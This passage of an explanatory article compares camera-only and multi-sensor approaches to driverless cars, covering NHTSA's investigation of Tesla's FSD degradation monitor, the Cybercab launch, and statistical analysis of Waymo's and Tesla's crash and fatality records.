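| Supplies its own signal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can tell a red light from a green one | Yes | No | No |
| Weak in | Glare, darkness, fog, dust | Fog, dust, heavy rain | Fine detail, stationary objects |

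Low sun mainly affects the camera, so radar or lidar could compensate. Dust and fog are harder to handle because they can block both cameras and lidar. Stanley, the Stanford car that won a 132-mile desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, carried all three kinds of sensor. Miller writes that when dust from the vehicle ahead blocked its camera and lidar, radar could still detect metal obstacles. But mud or ice can cover every sensor on a car. The sensors also usually share a power supply and the software that merges their data, and that software was the weak point in Tempe.

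In two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a white lorry that the vision system had not picked out against a bright sky. Miller cites these crashes as evidence of the limits of cameras. But Tesla had not yet begun dropping radar, so both cars had it too, and it did not prevent the crashes. The software that merges the sensors' data therefore also matters in interpreting them.

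### Tesla's case

Tesla argued for driving with cameras alone at an event in April 2019. Andrej Karpathy, then its senior director of AI, told the audience that they had driven there using only vision and a brain. He added that people had designed signs, traffic lights and the rest of the road for eyes, so the information is visual. Ashok Elluswamy, who now heads Tesla's AI work, repeated the argument at a conference in January 2026. Finviz quotes him as saying that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", because the cameras already capture enough information.

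Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, has also argued that adding a second kind of sensor does harm. When sensors disagree, the software has to decide which reading to use, and he considers this ambiguity more dangerous than having only one kind of sensor. According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article its publisher labels as AI-generated, Tesla developed its own high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, then abandoned it on the grounds that it lowered the system's signal-to-noise ratio.

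Adding a second sensor can make a car's distance estimates worse if the designers misjudge that sensor's errors. Suppose a camera's estimates are typically wrong by 2 metres and a radar's by 6, and the errors are independent. The best weighted average gives the camera nine times the radar's weight and is typically wrong by 1.9 metres. An average that weights both equally is typically wrong by 3.2 metres, which is worse than using the camera alone.

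But suppose glare raises the camera's typical error to 20 metres. If the software recognises this and gives the radar more weight, the combined error is under 6 metres. The radar reduces the error by about 70 percent in glare, compared with only 5 percent in clear conditions. A company that drove most of its test miles in good light and judged radar by its average performance could honestly conclude that it wasn't worth the trouble. Removing the radar ends its disagreements with the camera, but those disagreements are also a sign that the camera may be wrong.

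Cost is the third part of the argument. Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo car may have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car. Cheap hardware let Tesla put many more cars on the road and collect their data. Tesla had data from over a billion miles driven by cars with Autopilot, compared with roughly 10 million miles for Waymo. Its engineers could look for situations that the network handled badly, collect similar examples from the fleet, retrain the network and send it back to the cars.

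Both advantages have limits. According to 试驾备忘录, the price of an automotive lidar in China has fallen to the thousands of yuan (hundreds of dollars), and cars costing around 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) now come with one. Training on more washed-out images cannot teach a network to find an outline that none of them contains, but it can teach the network to detect that the camera is blinded and slow the car down.

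Tesla also has a strong commercial reason to believe that cameras are enough. It has sold millions of cars that depend on them, and it charges American drivers $99 a month for FSD, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. If driverless operation required lidar or radar, those cars would need new hardware. Musk predicted in 2019 that more than a million Teslas would have complete self-driving hardware and features by mid-2020. Miller notes that the prediction was still unfulfilled in late 2025.

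### Waymo's reply

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts part of Tesla's argument. In a 2026 talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he called human driving a "proof of existence" for driving by sight. He said cameras alone are a reasonable choice for a product that assists a driver or only has to roughly match human performance. But he said that for a driverless car that should be much safer than people, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

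Engineers describe reliability in nines, so 99.9 percent is three nines. According to Electrek (2026), Dolgov said that each additional nine takes about ten times as much effort as the last. A demonstration may need only one nine. The danger is choosing the technology that improves fastest at first but stops improving before the product is safe enough.

An invented example shows how the curve can flatten. Suppose a camera-only car has 100 dangerous failures per million hours that better software could fix, and 5 caused by information missing from the image. If engineers halve the first group each year, the total falls from 105 to about 8 after five years and about 5 after ten, where it stays. With a second sensor that prevents 90% of the failures caused by missing information, the total after ten years is about 0.6. At the start, however, the car with the second sensor has 100.5 failures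 and the camera-only car has 105, a difference that would be hard to detect. Rapid progress by Tesla would therefore neither refute nor support Dolgov's view.

The level at which the curve flattens also depends on how the car drives. A car that slows down whenever its image deteriorates avoids some collisions but takes longer to arrive. Dolgov's argument is strongest for a service that must keep normal speeds in all weather.

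Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes the stronger claim that after all those miles "the data is clear" and cameras are insufficient. But Waymo's cars drove those miles with three kinds of sensor, so the mileage alone can't establish how they would have driven with cameras only. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, described a more relevant comparison in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In training its models, Waymo found that visibility was far better with all the sensors than with one or more removed. Waymo's post gives no figures for this, and removing two kinds of sensor from a system designed around three may impair it more than lacking them would impair a system designed for cameras alone.

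Thirumalai was more cautious a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that he would not say directly whether camera-only systems were safe for public roads, and that he thought nobody could statistically compare Waymo's system with another because comparable safety metrics were lacking.

Waymo has its own interest in the answer. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry and regulators to adopt favour a company with a long head start in testing, and that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate. A belief that driverless cars need expensive sensors would also keep cheaper competitors out. Still, Waymo pays for the sensors itself and has been trying to reduce their number. According to Crypto News Navigator, Waymo's robotaxis carried 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, and the next version was to have 13 cameras and four lidars but keep all six radars.

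Even Waymo relies on cameras alone for some functions. In Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, Dolgov says that the sensors are "not backups to each other", because each contributes something the others lack. Waymo's post says cameras read signs and detect the colours of traffic lights, which lidar and radar can't check. A rule against relying on cameras alone for any safety-critical function would therefore affect Waymo as well as Tesla, while a rule that covered only the detection of solid obstacles would affect just Tesla.

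### How good is the comparison with human eyes?

Dolgov and Karpathy agree that driving by sight is possible, because people do it. How much this proves depends on whether a car's cameras and software can do what a driver's eyes and brain do, and on whether driving as well as a person is good enough.

Cameras and eyes differ in dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest things that a sensor can record together. Miller considers the eye superior, partly because it has separate cells for dim light, but dynamic range alone doesn't show that cameras are worse. Many automotive cameras combine several exposures to reach an advertised range of about a million to one, which the eye probably can't match at a single moment. The eye's advantage is that it adapts to an enormous range of light over time, although adapting to darkness takes many minutes.

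According to NHTSA, Tesla claimed on an earnings call in April 2025 that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation glare causes. A camera normally processes its raw measurements into a picture suited to human viewers, which discards some detail. Tesla's method presumably gives the network something closer to the raw measurements, which would preserve faint contrasts.

But this can't restore information that never reached the sensor in usable form. Suppose one point of the sensor receives 200 photons from the road and another receives 100 from a dark car. Sunlight scattering inside the lens then adds 10,000 to both. The number of photons varies randomly by about its square root, here about 100, so the variation is as large as the difference between the road and the car. Averaging over hundreds of neighbouring points might still reveal the car, but a distant pedestrian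 could disappear. If the extra light fills both points to their limit, they give identical readings and averaging can't help. Tesla's word "eliminates" may well be accurate for moderate glare, but it is hard to believe for all glare.

Drivers can also lower a visor, put on sunglasses or lean to one side to avoid glare, while a car's cameras are fixed. A Tesla has eight cameras that monitor the road continuously, which is an advantage over people. However, the forward-facing cameras are exposed to the same glare from the sun, often through the same windscreen, so they tend to fail at the same time.

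Elluswamy's argument is strongest on the use of context. The slowing car and the waving bystander in the Arizona video would have been enough to make a careful driver slow down. Thirumalai's answer, that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much", is true of finding the Toyota but less true of recognizing that something was wrong. Better software might have prevented the collision without detecting the obstacle. Earlier experiments with vision-language models suggest that using context this way is possible but still fragile.

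This caution means driving more slowly. If glare leaves only 30 metres of road clearly visible, a car has to slow to about 36 mph to be able to stop within that distance. Driving that slowly on an interstate would itself be dangerous, because the drivers behind may be dazzled too. A car with a lidar that still detects obstacles could drive faster.

Drivers dazzled by the sun do hit people, so matching human sight means accepting some of those deaths. Yet many crashes have little to do with sight. If drunk, sleepy, distracted or reckless drivers caused 60 percent of crashes, a camera-only car that avoided all of these and otherwise drove like a person would crash 60 percent less often. A car that sees only as well as a person could therefore be safer than a human driver, though Dolgov's concession might suggest otherwise. It would still have the crashes that even an attentive driver can't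 avoid, plus those caused by its own peculiar mistakes. The fleet's crash rate would show whether the total is lower.

### The federal investigation

NHTSA has been examining how FSD behaves when its cameras are impaired. It opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of about 2.4 million Teslas on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in glare, fog or dust. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded this to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then the investigation covered 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, including Story's death and one other injury. The agency said it would also analyse six recent incidents that might be related.

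NHTSA alleges a defect in the degradation detection system, a runtime monitor that Tesla introduced when it began removing radar. The monitor is meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one.

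Tesla began working on the update on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the Arizona death to the agency. It later judged that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it.

Coverage is the share of all dangerous failures that the safeguards catch. NHTSA selected these nine incidents because they ended in crashes, so the list leaves out every time the monitor gave a timely warning and the driver braked. The new monitor's three out of nine is therefore not an estimate of its coverage. Suppose the cameras had failed dangerously 1,000 times and the old monitor had helped prevent a crash in all but these nine cases. Its coverage would be 99.1 percent, and preventing three more crashes would raise that to 99.4 percent. If the cameras had failed only 12 times, with the same nine crashes, coverage would rise from 25 to 50 percent.

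An update that "may have affected" three crashes might not have prevented any of them. The count of nine may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the numbers needed to make a better estimate. These included how often the monitor correctly detected impaired vision, missed it, or raised a false alarm, and how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used to train and test it. The agency also asked which cars have direct photon-counting and whether it would have helped in each crash. It also wanted to know whether Tesla's changes to reduce needless braking in poor visibility had made the system miss more real obstacles.

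Some of NHTSA's questions concern the driver. It asked why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked whether public statements by Tesla and Musk were accurate, including Musk's that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and Tesla's that it can drive in a whiteout. A driver who believes these statements has little reason to take over when glare hides the road.

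NHTSA also asked for the tests, reports and messages behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks bears on Tesla's understanding of the limits of a system without radar. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla thought radar was valuable, but the letter doesn't include the document's findings or show whether the title was serious.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. As of early December 2026, no reports had appeared of a recall or of NHTSA closing the case. Tesla had meanwhile released version 15 of FSD, which, according to 试驾备忘录, adjusts the car's speed better in bad weather. Musk approved of one owner's account of driving in fog, but a single account cannot replace a test.

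A more recent crash may not fit the same pattern. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not established whether FSD was active or whether poor visibility played any part.

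### The Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin. Like other Teslas, it has no radar or lidar. If its cameras miss a stopped vehicle, a passenger who notices can't brake, and a remote assistant would probably be too late.

NHTSA is investigating whether FSD's degradation monitor warns the driver in time, but a Cybercab has no driver to warn. Its monitor would have to make the car slow down or stop safely by itself, using cameras that have just failed. An update that satisfied NHTSA in the FSD case could still be inadequate for the Cybercab.

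The day after the launch, NHTSA opened an investigation of the Cybercab, but on a different matter. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, without advance approval. NHTSA wants to know how Tesla certified a car that lacks the usual controls, and whether it decided that some of the standards didn't apply. According to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, the investigation covers about 1,000 cars. A maker whose vehicles don't meet the standards can ask for an exemption for up to 2,500 of them a year. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said this limit would not apply to the Cybercab. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, says there is no reasonable interpretation under which the car complies.

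NHTSA followed up with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. Rivers (2026) explains in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that one concerned a standard requiring a foot control for the brakes. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. The public version of its reply is a single sentence stating that the entire file is confidential. In October, NHTSA opened a separate probe into Tesla robotaxis that allegedly exceeded speed limits in school zones, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*.

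A Cybercab could pass the certification review without anyone in government having judged whether eight cameras are enough. NHTSA says it is preparing eight federal rules, but the ones it names concern brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors, and would not require a second kind of sensor. EVwire reports that the agency is also developing requirements for how automated vehicles perform in real driving. Such a requirement could have the same effect as a sensor rule. If a car had to stop for an obstacle while driving into low sun, for instance, Tesla could try to pass with cameras alone and would need something else only if it failed.

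### Which conclusion the evidence reaches

The narrowest claim, that Tesla's degradation monitor is defective, has the best support. NHTSA alleges that several times the monitor gave no warning, or warned too late, in ordinary glare, fog or dust. The number of times the monitor was needed is missing, and it matters because nine failures in a million would be much less serious than nine in twelve. If NHTSA proves its case, Tesla can fix the monitor and go on using cameras alone.

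Nothing in the investigation suggests that cameras are unsuitable for cars in general. Waymo's safety case also depends on them, since no other sensor on its cars can read a traffic light.

It is harder to settle whether cameras alone are unsuitable. In strong glare, dense fog and dust, they lose information that at least one other type of sensor would usually keep. That is a good argument for adding a second type of sensor to a driverless car at motorway speed, which has no driver to take over and can't safely stop in its lane. The argument is much weaker for a car on slow city streets that stops when it can't see, or for one with an attentive driver. Dolgov himself considers cameras reasonable for driver assistance, but all nine crashes involved a driver-assistance system, so that may be too generous if the driver gets no warning.

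The crashes can't show that radar would have prevented them, because FSD wasn't using it and the radars Tesla once fitted might have ignored the stopped Toyota in Arizona. A direct test would be to record radar alongside the cameras without letting it control the car, then count the obstacles that only radar detected in glare and fog, and the false alarms it would have added. Tesla once ran a fleet with both sensors and later built a better radar, so it may already have much of this data.

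## How rare failures must be, and what driverless mileage shows

Counting the obstacles that only radar detects would measure what a second sensor adds, but not how often the car kills someone. Fatal crashes are so rare that even a fleet with none has to drive hundreds of millions of miles before its record is good evidence of a low fatality rate.

### What a record without deaths proves

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n miles without a fatal crash, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for λ:

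λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a fatal crash, the statistical rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that its true rate of fatal crashes is below three per 100 million miles.

About 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2024. To show that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would need to drive 3/0.000000012, or about 250 million miles, without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) with an earlier death rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

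Each death along the way raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 646 million |

A fleet safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. Cars twice as safe as people would still cause an average of 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, so they would have only a 22 percent chance of causing none. Showing a modest improvement takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating a death rate 20 percent below the human one would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars.

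Showing that an aircraft system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Human driving causes 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which at an average of 30 mph is one death every 2.8 million hours, a rate about 360 times the aviation limit. A driverless car could therefore be much safer than a human driver and still fall far short of what regulators expect from an airliner's flight controls.

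Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained in 1993 why engineers can't use redundancy to shorten the testing of software. If two separate channels each have a proven failure rate below one in 30,000 hours, multiplying the rates gives about one in a billion, but only if the channels fail independently. Confirming that with enough precision means looking for joint failures over billions of hours, which is the test the engineers hoped to avoid.

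### Updates, new places and prior evidence

The rule of three also assumes that λ stays the same, but companies keep changing the software. If a fleet drives 250 million miles on ten successive versions, each version has only 25 million miles, which alone supports an upper limit of 12 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the national rate. Waymo explains on its safety site that it combines the mileage of all its releases because dividing it would leave too few crashes to analyse. That is a reasonable way to measure what the service has done so far, but it can't detect faults introduced by later updates.

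New places cause a similar problem, because an overall crash rate is an average weighted by how much the fleet drives in each set of conditions. Suppose a car has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on dry or wet roads and 20 in snow. In a city without snow, its rate is 0.5. In a city where 5 percent of its miles are in snow, the rate almost triples to about 1.5. No amount of driving in the first city would have revealed this. Waymo says the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall.

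Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London showed in 1993 that a clean record is weak evidence of future reliability. If someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After a year without failures, the chance of another such year is only one in two, and greater confidence has to come from other evidence.

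Such evidence can count as miles already driven. If earlier tests count as 150 million miles without a death, a fleet needs only 100 million more to reach 250 million. It is hard to decide how many miles the tests should count for. Miles driven on an older version of the software should count for something, but perhaps only half or a tenth as much, depending on what changed.

Waymo has also tested its software in simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software wouldn't repeat those human mistakes, but it is little evidence about mistakes that only software makes, because crashes between human drivers don't include any.

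### Waymo's injury record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they allow firmer conclusions. Waymo's mileage is also growing quickly. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and the company's safety site now lists 271.3 million through June.

Waymo's researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons at two earlier stages. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 2.8 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only three crashes, so its 95 percent interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 1.2, but the whole interval is below the human rate.

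*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by much the same team, covers 56.7 million miles. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 85 percent less frequent than for human drivers (interval 39 to 99 percent). Injury crashes with another vehicle at junctions were 96 percent less frequent (interval 87 to 99 percent).

The method has stayed broadly the same. Waymo's crash data come from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA. The human figures come from police records and state mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. People leave about a third of injury crashes unreported to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

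The human crash rate is based on the number of vehicles that crash, not the number of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done as well as they did, but it would look twice as bad if the human rate counted crashes.

Waymo publishes its latest results as rates and percentages. The table converts them into counts and adds 95 percent Poisson intervals, which account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for errors in the estimate for human drivers.

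| Crashes with | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The count of three may be slightly low, because Waymo leaves out a crash if it can't obtain the police report in time. But several missing cases would not change the conclusion.

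A larger uncertainty is which human crash rate to compare against. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a rate of 1.27 for the whole urban area, or about 1.9 after the same correction for unreported crashes. Most of the gap probably comes from Waymo's emphasis on dense districts, where crashes are more common. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90 percent below its benchmark and still 64 percent below the corrected IIHS rate.

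Time of day could also distort comparisons between Waymo and human drivers. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, which covers 127 million Waymo miles, found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were at least double the average. Waymo still had significantly fewer injury and airbag crashes than human drivers at every time and on every day studied.

The benchmark also includes drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers, so a car can be safer than the benchmark without being as safe as an attentive driver. Waymo doesn't have the mileage data to calculate a separate rate for attentive drivers. If attentive drivers had a third fewer injury crashes than the average, Waymo's rate would still be 73 percent below theirs. But a regulator who thinks a machine should match the best drivers would need a stricter benchmark.

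### An independent check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint by IIHS staff, provides the best evidence from outside the company. It covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. The team reduced 1,692 reports from all driverless companies to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that were not crashes or that happened off public roads or under manual control, leaving 736.

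Many of these crashes were too minor for an ordinary driver to report, so the researchers read each description and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have told the police. They counted 22 percent as reportable or possibly reportable, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas drove about 222 billion miles.

Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate, with an uncertainty interval of 60 to 75 percent. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. It was slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

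Deciding which crashes to count was partly subjective. The researchers checked their decisions against the reports and found that police had been involved in only 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 68 percent of the definite ones, so they had probably counted more crashes against Waymo than a strict comparison would have.

Other differences favour Waymo. Nearly half of its crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes, so it may drive more on slow streets. The car was also empty in about half of its crashes, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that its airbag results are about as good as its injury results, and an airbag inflates whether or not anyone is in the car. Empty seats therefore probably don't explain most of the difference in injuries.

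Waymo's software includes neural networks of the kind that fail unpredictably on unfamiliar images, yet the complete system injures people less often than human drivers do on the streets it serves. This evidence is strong enough to show that a system can contain brittle perception and still be safer than human drivers in this sense. The figures aren't enough to tell how much of the difference is due to the extra sensors, cautious driving or careful choice of streets.

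### Why driverless cars are hit from behind

Cummings draws a less favourable conclusion from the types of crash. In about half of the driverless crashes she studied, the car was hit from behind, compared with 30 percent for human drivers. She suspects the cause is phantom braking, or braking for obstacles that aren't there.

But a larger share of rear-end strikes doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate of them, because the rate also depends on how often the fleet crashes overall. On Cummings's figures, a self-driving fleet's rear-end rate relative to people's is its relative overall crash rate times 50/30. If the fleet crashes less than 60 percent as often as people, it is also struck from behind less often. A fleet that crashed 68 percent less often, as Waymo did in the IIHS study, would be struck from behind about 47 percent less often.

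Waymo's own data show the same effect. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 48 percent of its injury crashes but only 17 percent of those expected from human drivers. Waymo still had fewer of them than expected, 88 rather than 169. Their share is larger because other types were reduced even more. For example, there were 15 crashes at junctions, compared with 404 expected.

The IIHS study separates two-vehicle rear-end crashes by which car struck the other. Waymos were struck from behind 40 percent less often than human-driven cars, but the interval runs from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often, so this could still be chance. Waymos struck the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often, with two such crashes in 50 million miles compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. This is the most relevant result for critics of computer vision, because the function that failed in the Arizona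 crash was detecting a slow or stopped vehicle ahead. But the result comes from city streets and from cars that also carry lidar and radar.

Cummings could still be right that needless braking causes some of the strikes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most involved serious mistakes by other drivers, but when Waymo made a mistake, it was usually excessive caution, and one crash followed a stop on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. Counts of cars struck from behind include both cars waiting properly at a red light and cars that created a hazard by stopping in a freeway lane. To measure phantom braking, researchers would need to know how often the car brakes hard with nothing in front of it, including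 when nobody hits it.

### Deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so how researchers count them matters more. *Has Waymo caused a fatal crash*, a page by the law firm Reyes Law, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos through August 2026 and finds no proof that Waymo caused any of the deaths.

In the first, on 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo was stopped at a red light in San Francisco with another car behind it. A speeding SUV hit them from behind, causing a six-car pile-up that killed one person and injured five, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In the second, a motorcyclist in Tempe rear-ended a Waymo and was then hit by another car. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* cites a columnist and former Waymo adviser who thought the company was apparently not to blame. The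 third appears to be a crash near Dallas that was still under investigation.

The IIHS data are a better comparison for these three crashes than the national death rate, which counts people killed rather than vehicles involved and includes freeways. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles on similar roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been involved in about six fatal crashes in its 271 million miles.

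Three fatal crashes is half the six expected at the human rate, but the Poisson upper limit for three events is 7.8, or 2.9 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes 15 percent of the time. The crash count covers July and August but the mileage doesn't, and adding Waymo's likely mileage for those months would reduce this to about 10 percent. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven enough for a statistical comparison of deaths.

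Waymo's record would look better if only the crashes it caused were counted. If it caused none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the human rate would then have to exclude blameless drivers too. If two-thirds of the drivers in fatal crashes helped cause them, the human rate would be about 1.5, and Waymo's upper limit would be just below it. That advantage isn't secure, because if investigators found that Waymo had caused the Dallas crash, its limit would rise to 1.7 and the advantage would no longer be statistically established.

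Insurance claims are another way to account for responsibility. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human drivers. They found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of recent-model cars. This supports the view that Waymo rarely causes injuries, but it provides little evidence about deaths, which are too rare over that distance to compare reliably.

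The 95 percent drop in serious injuries doesn't show that deaths fell as much. Among human drivers, about one in ten crashes with a serious injury or worse is fatal. At that ratio, Waymo's three such crashes would have included about 0.3 fatal ones. But two of the three were fatal if, as seems likely, they include the San Francisco and Tempe crashes. With so few cases, this could easily be chance, but it shows why deaths need to be counted separately. A car that avoids many mistakes of its own can still do little about an SUV that hits it from behind at high speed.

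### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla's driverless service is too young for such a comparison. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and started offering some rides without one in January 2026. By early 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA over what Electrek estimates were roughly 800,000 miles. That is more than 17 crashes per million miles, compared with about four police-reported crashes per million for human drivers in the IIHS study.

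However, the two figures measure different things. Tesla's reports include crashes that an ordinary driver might not report, which makes its record look worse. The employee on board could stop the car and may have prevented some crashes, which makes the record look better. Tesla has also blacked out the descriptions in its reports, so outsiders can't separate the minor crashes from the serious ones, as the IIHS did for Waymo.

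Even with no deaths, 800,000 miles would prove little about safety. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the death rate at 375 per 100 million miles, about 300 times the national rate. Tesla's billions of supervised miles can't show how safe the cars would be without a driver unless someone works out what would have happened each time the driver took over.

A difference between the two companies would not settle the dispute about sensors either, because they also differ in software, routes, speeds and years of experience. A useful comparison would need at least driverless mileage and readable crash reports from both, for the same city and period. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage but other companies do not, so nobody can calculate those companies' crash rates.

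### What injury rates leave out

Some failures barely affect an injury rate because, by luck, they usually hurt no one. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its lights flashing and stop sign out, since children may be crossing. Waymos drove past such buses about 20 times in Austin, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation, according to bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to fix their software, but *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the incidents continued afterwards.

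Suppose one illegal pass in 5,000 hits a child. Twenty passes would then hit 0.004 children on average, so the injury statistics would almost certainly not reveal the problem. A fleet fifty times larger that made the same mistake at the same rate would make 1,000 illegal passes in the same period and hit 0.2 children on average, or about one child every five periods. Regulators can act on the illegal passes without waiting for an injury, because they already know that the rule exists to protect children.

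A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 is harder to judge. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and estimates that a human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

The estimate assumes that the human would have been driving at a similar speed. Braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6², or 253. A car going about 16 mph, the square root of 253, could have stopped in the same distance. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that a crossing guard and other children were nearby, and NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough. The car's perception apparently worked well, so the question is whether it should have slowed down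 earlier given the scene.

Flooded streets pose a different perception problem because water can look like a flat road, and neither a camera nor lidar can reliably measure its depth. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because of floods, according to a headline carried by Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Suspending service is a sensible limit on the operational design domain, but it means the injury statistics contain little evidence about how the cars handle floods.

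Smoke impairs cameras and lidar much as fog does, so a car may stop for a cloud of smoke or fail to detect what is behind it. Construction sites change the road faster than companies can update their maps. In August 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco drove into wet concrete and got stuck. Nobody was hurt, so injury rates do not include the incident.

The same is true when a stationary car delays emergency services. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. Hawkins points out that blocked ambulances rarely appear in federal crash data. If a patient dies because an ambulance is late, none of the comparisons with human drivers will include the death, because no vehicle has crashed.

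Crash counts also largely miss phantom braking unless somebody hits the car. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Teslas after 354 owners complained of sudden braking, mostly on motorways. Complaints are a poor measure of how often it happens because many owners never complain, but they can reveal the problem.

### Faults that a whole fleet shares

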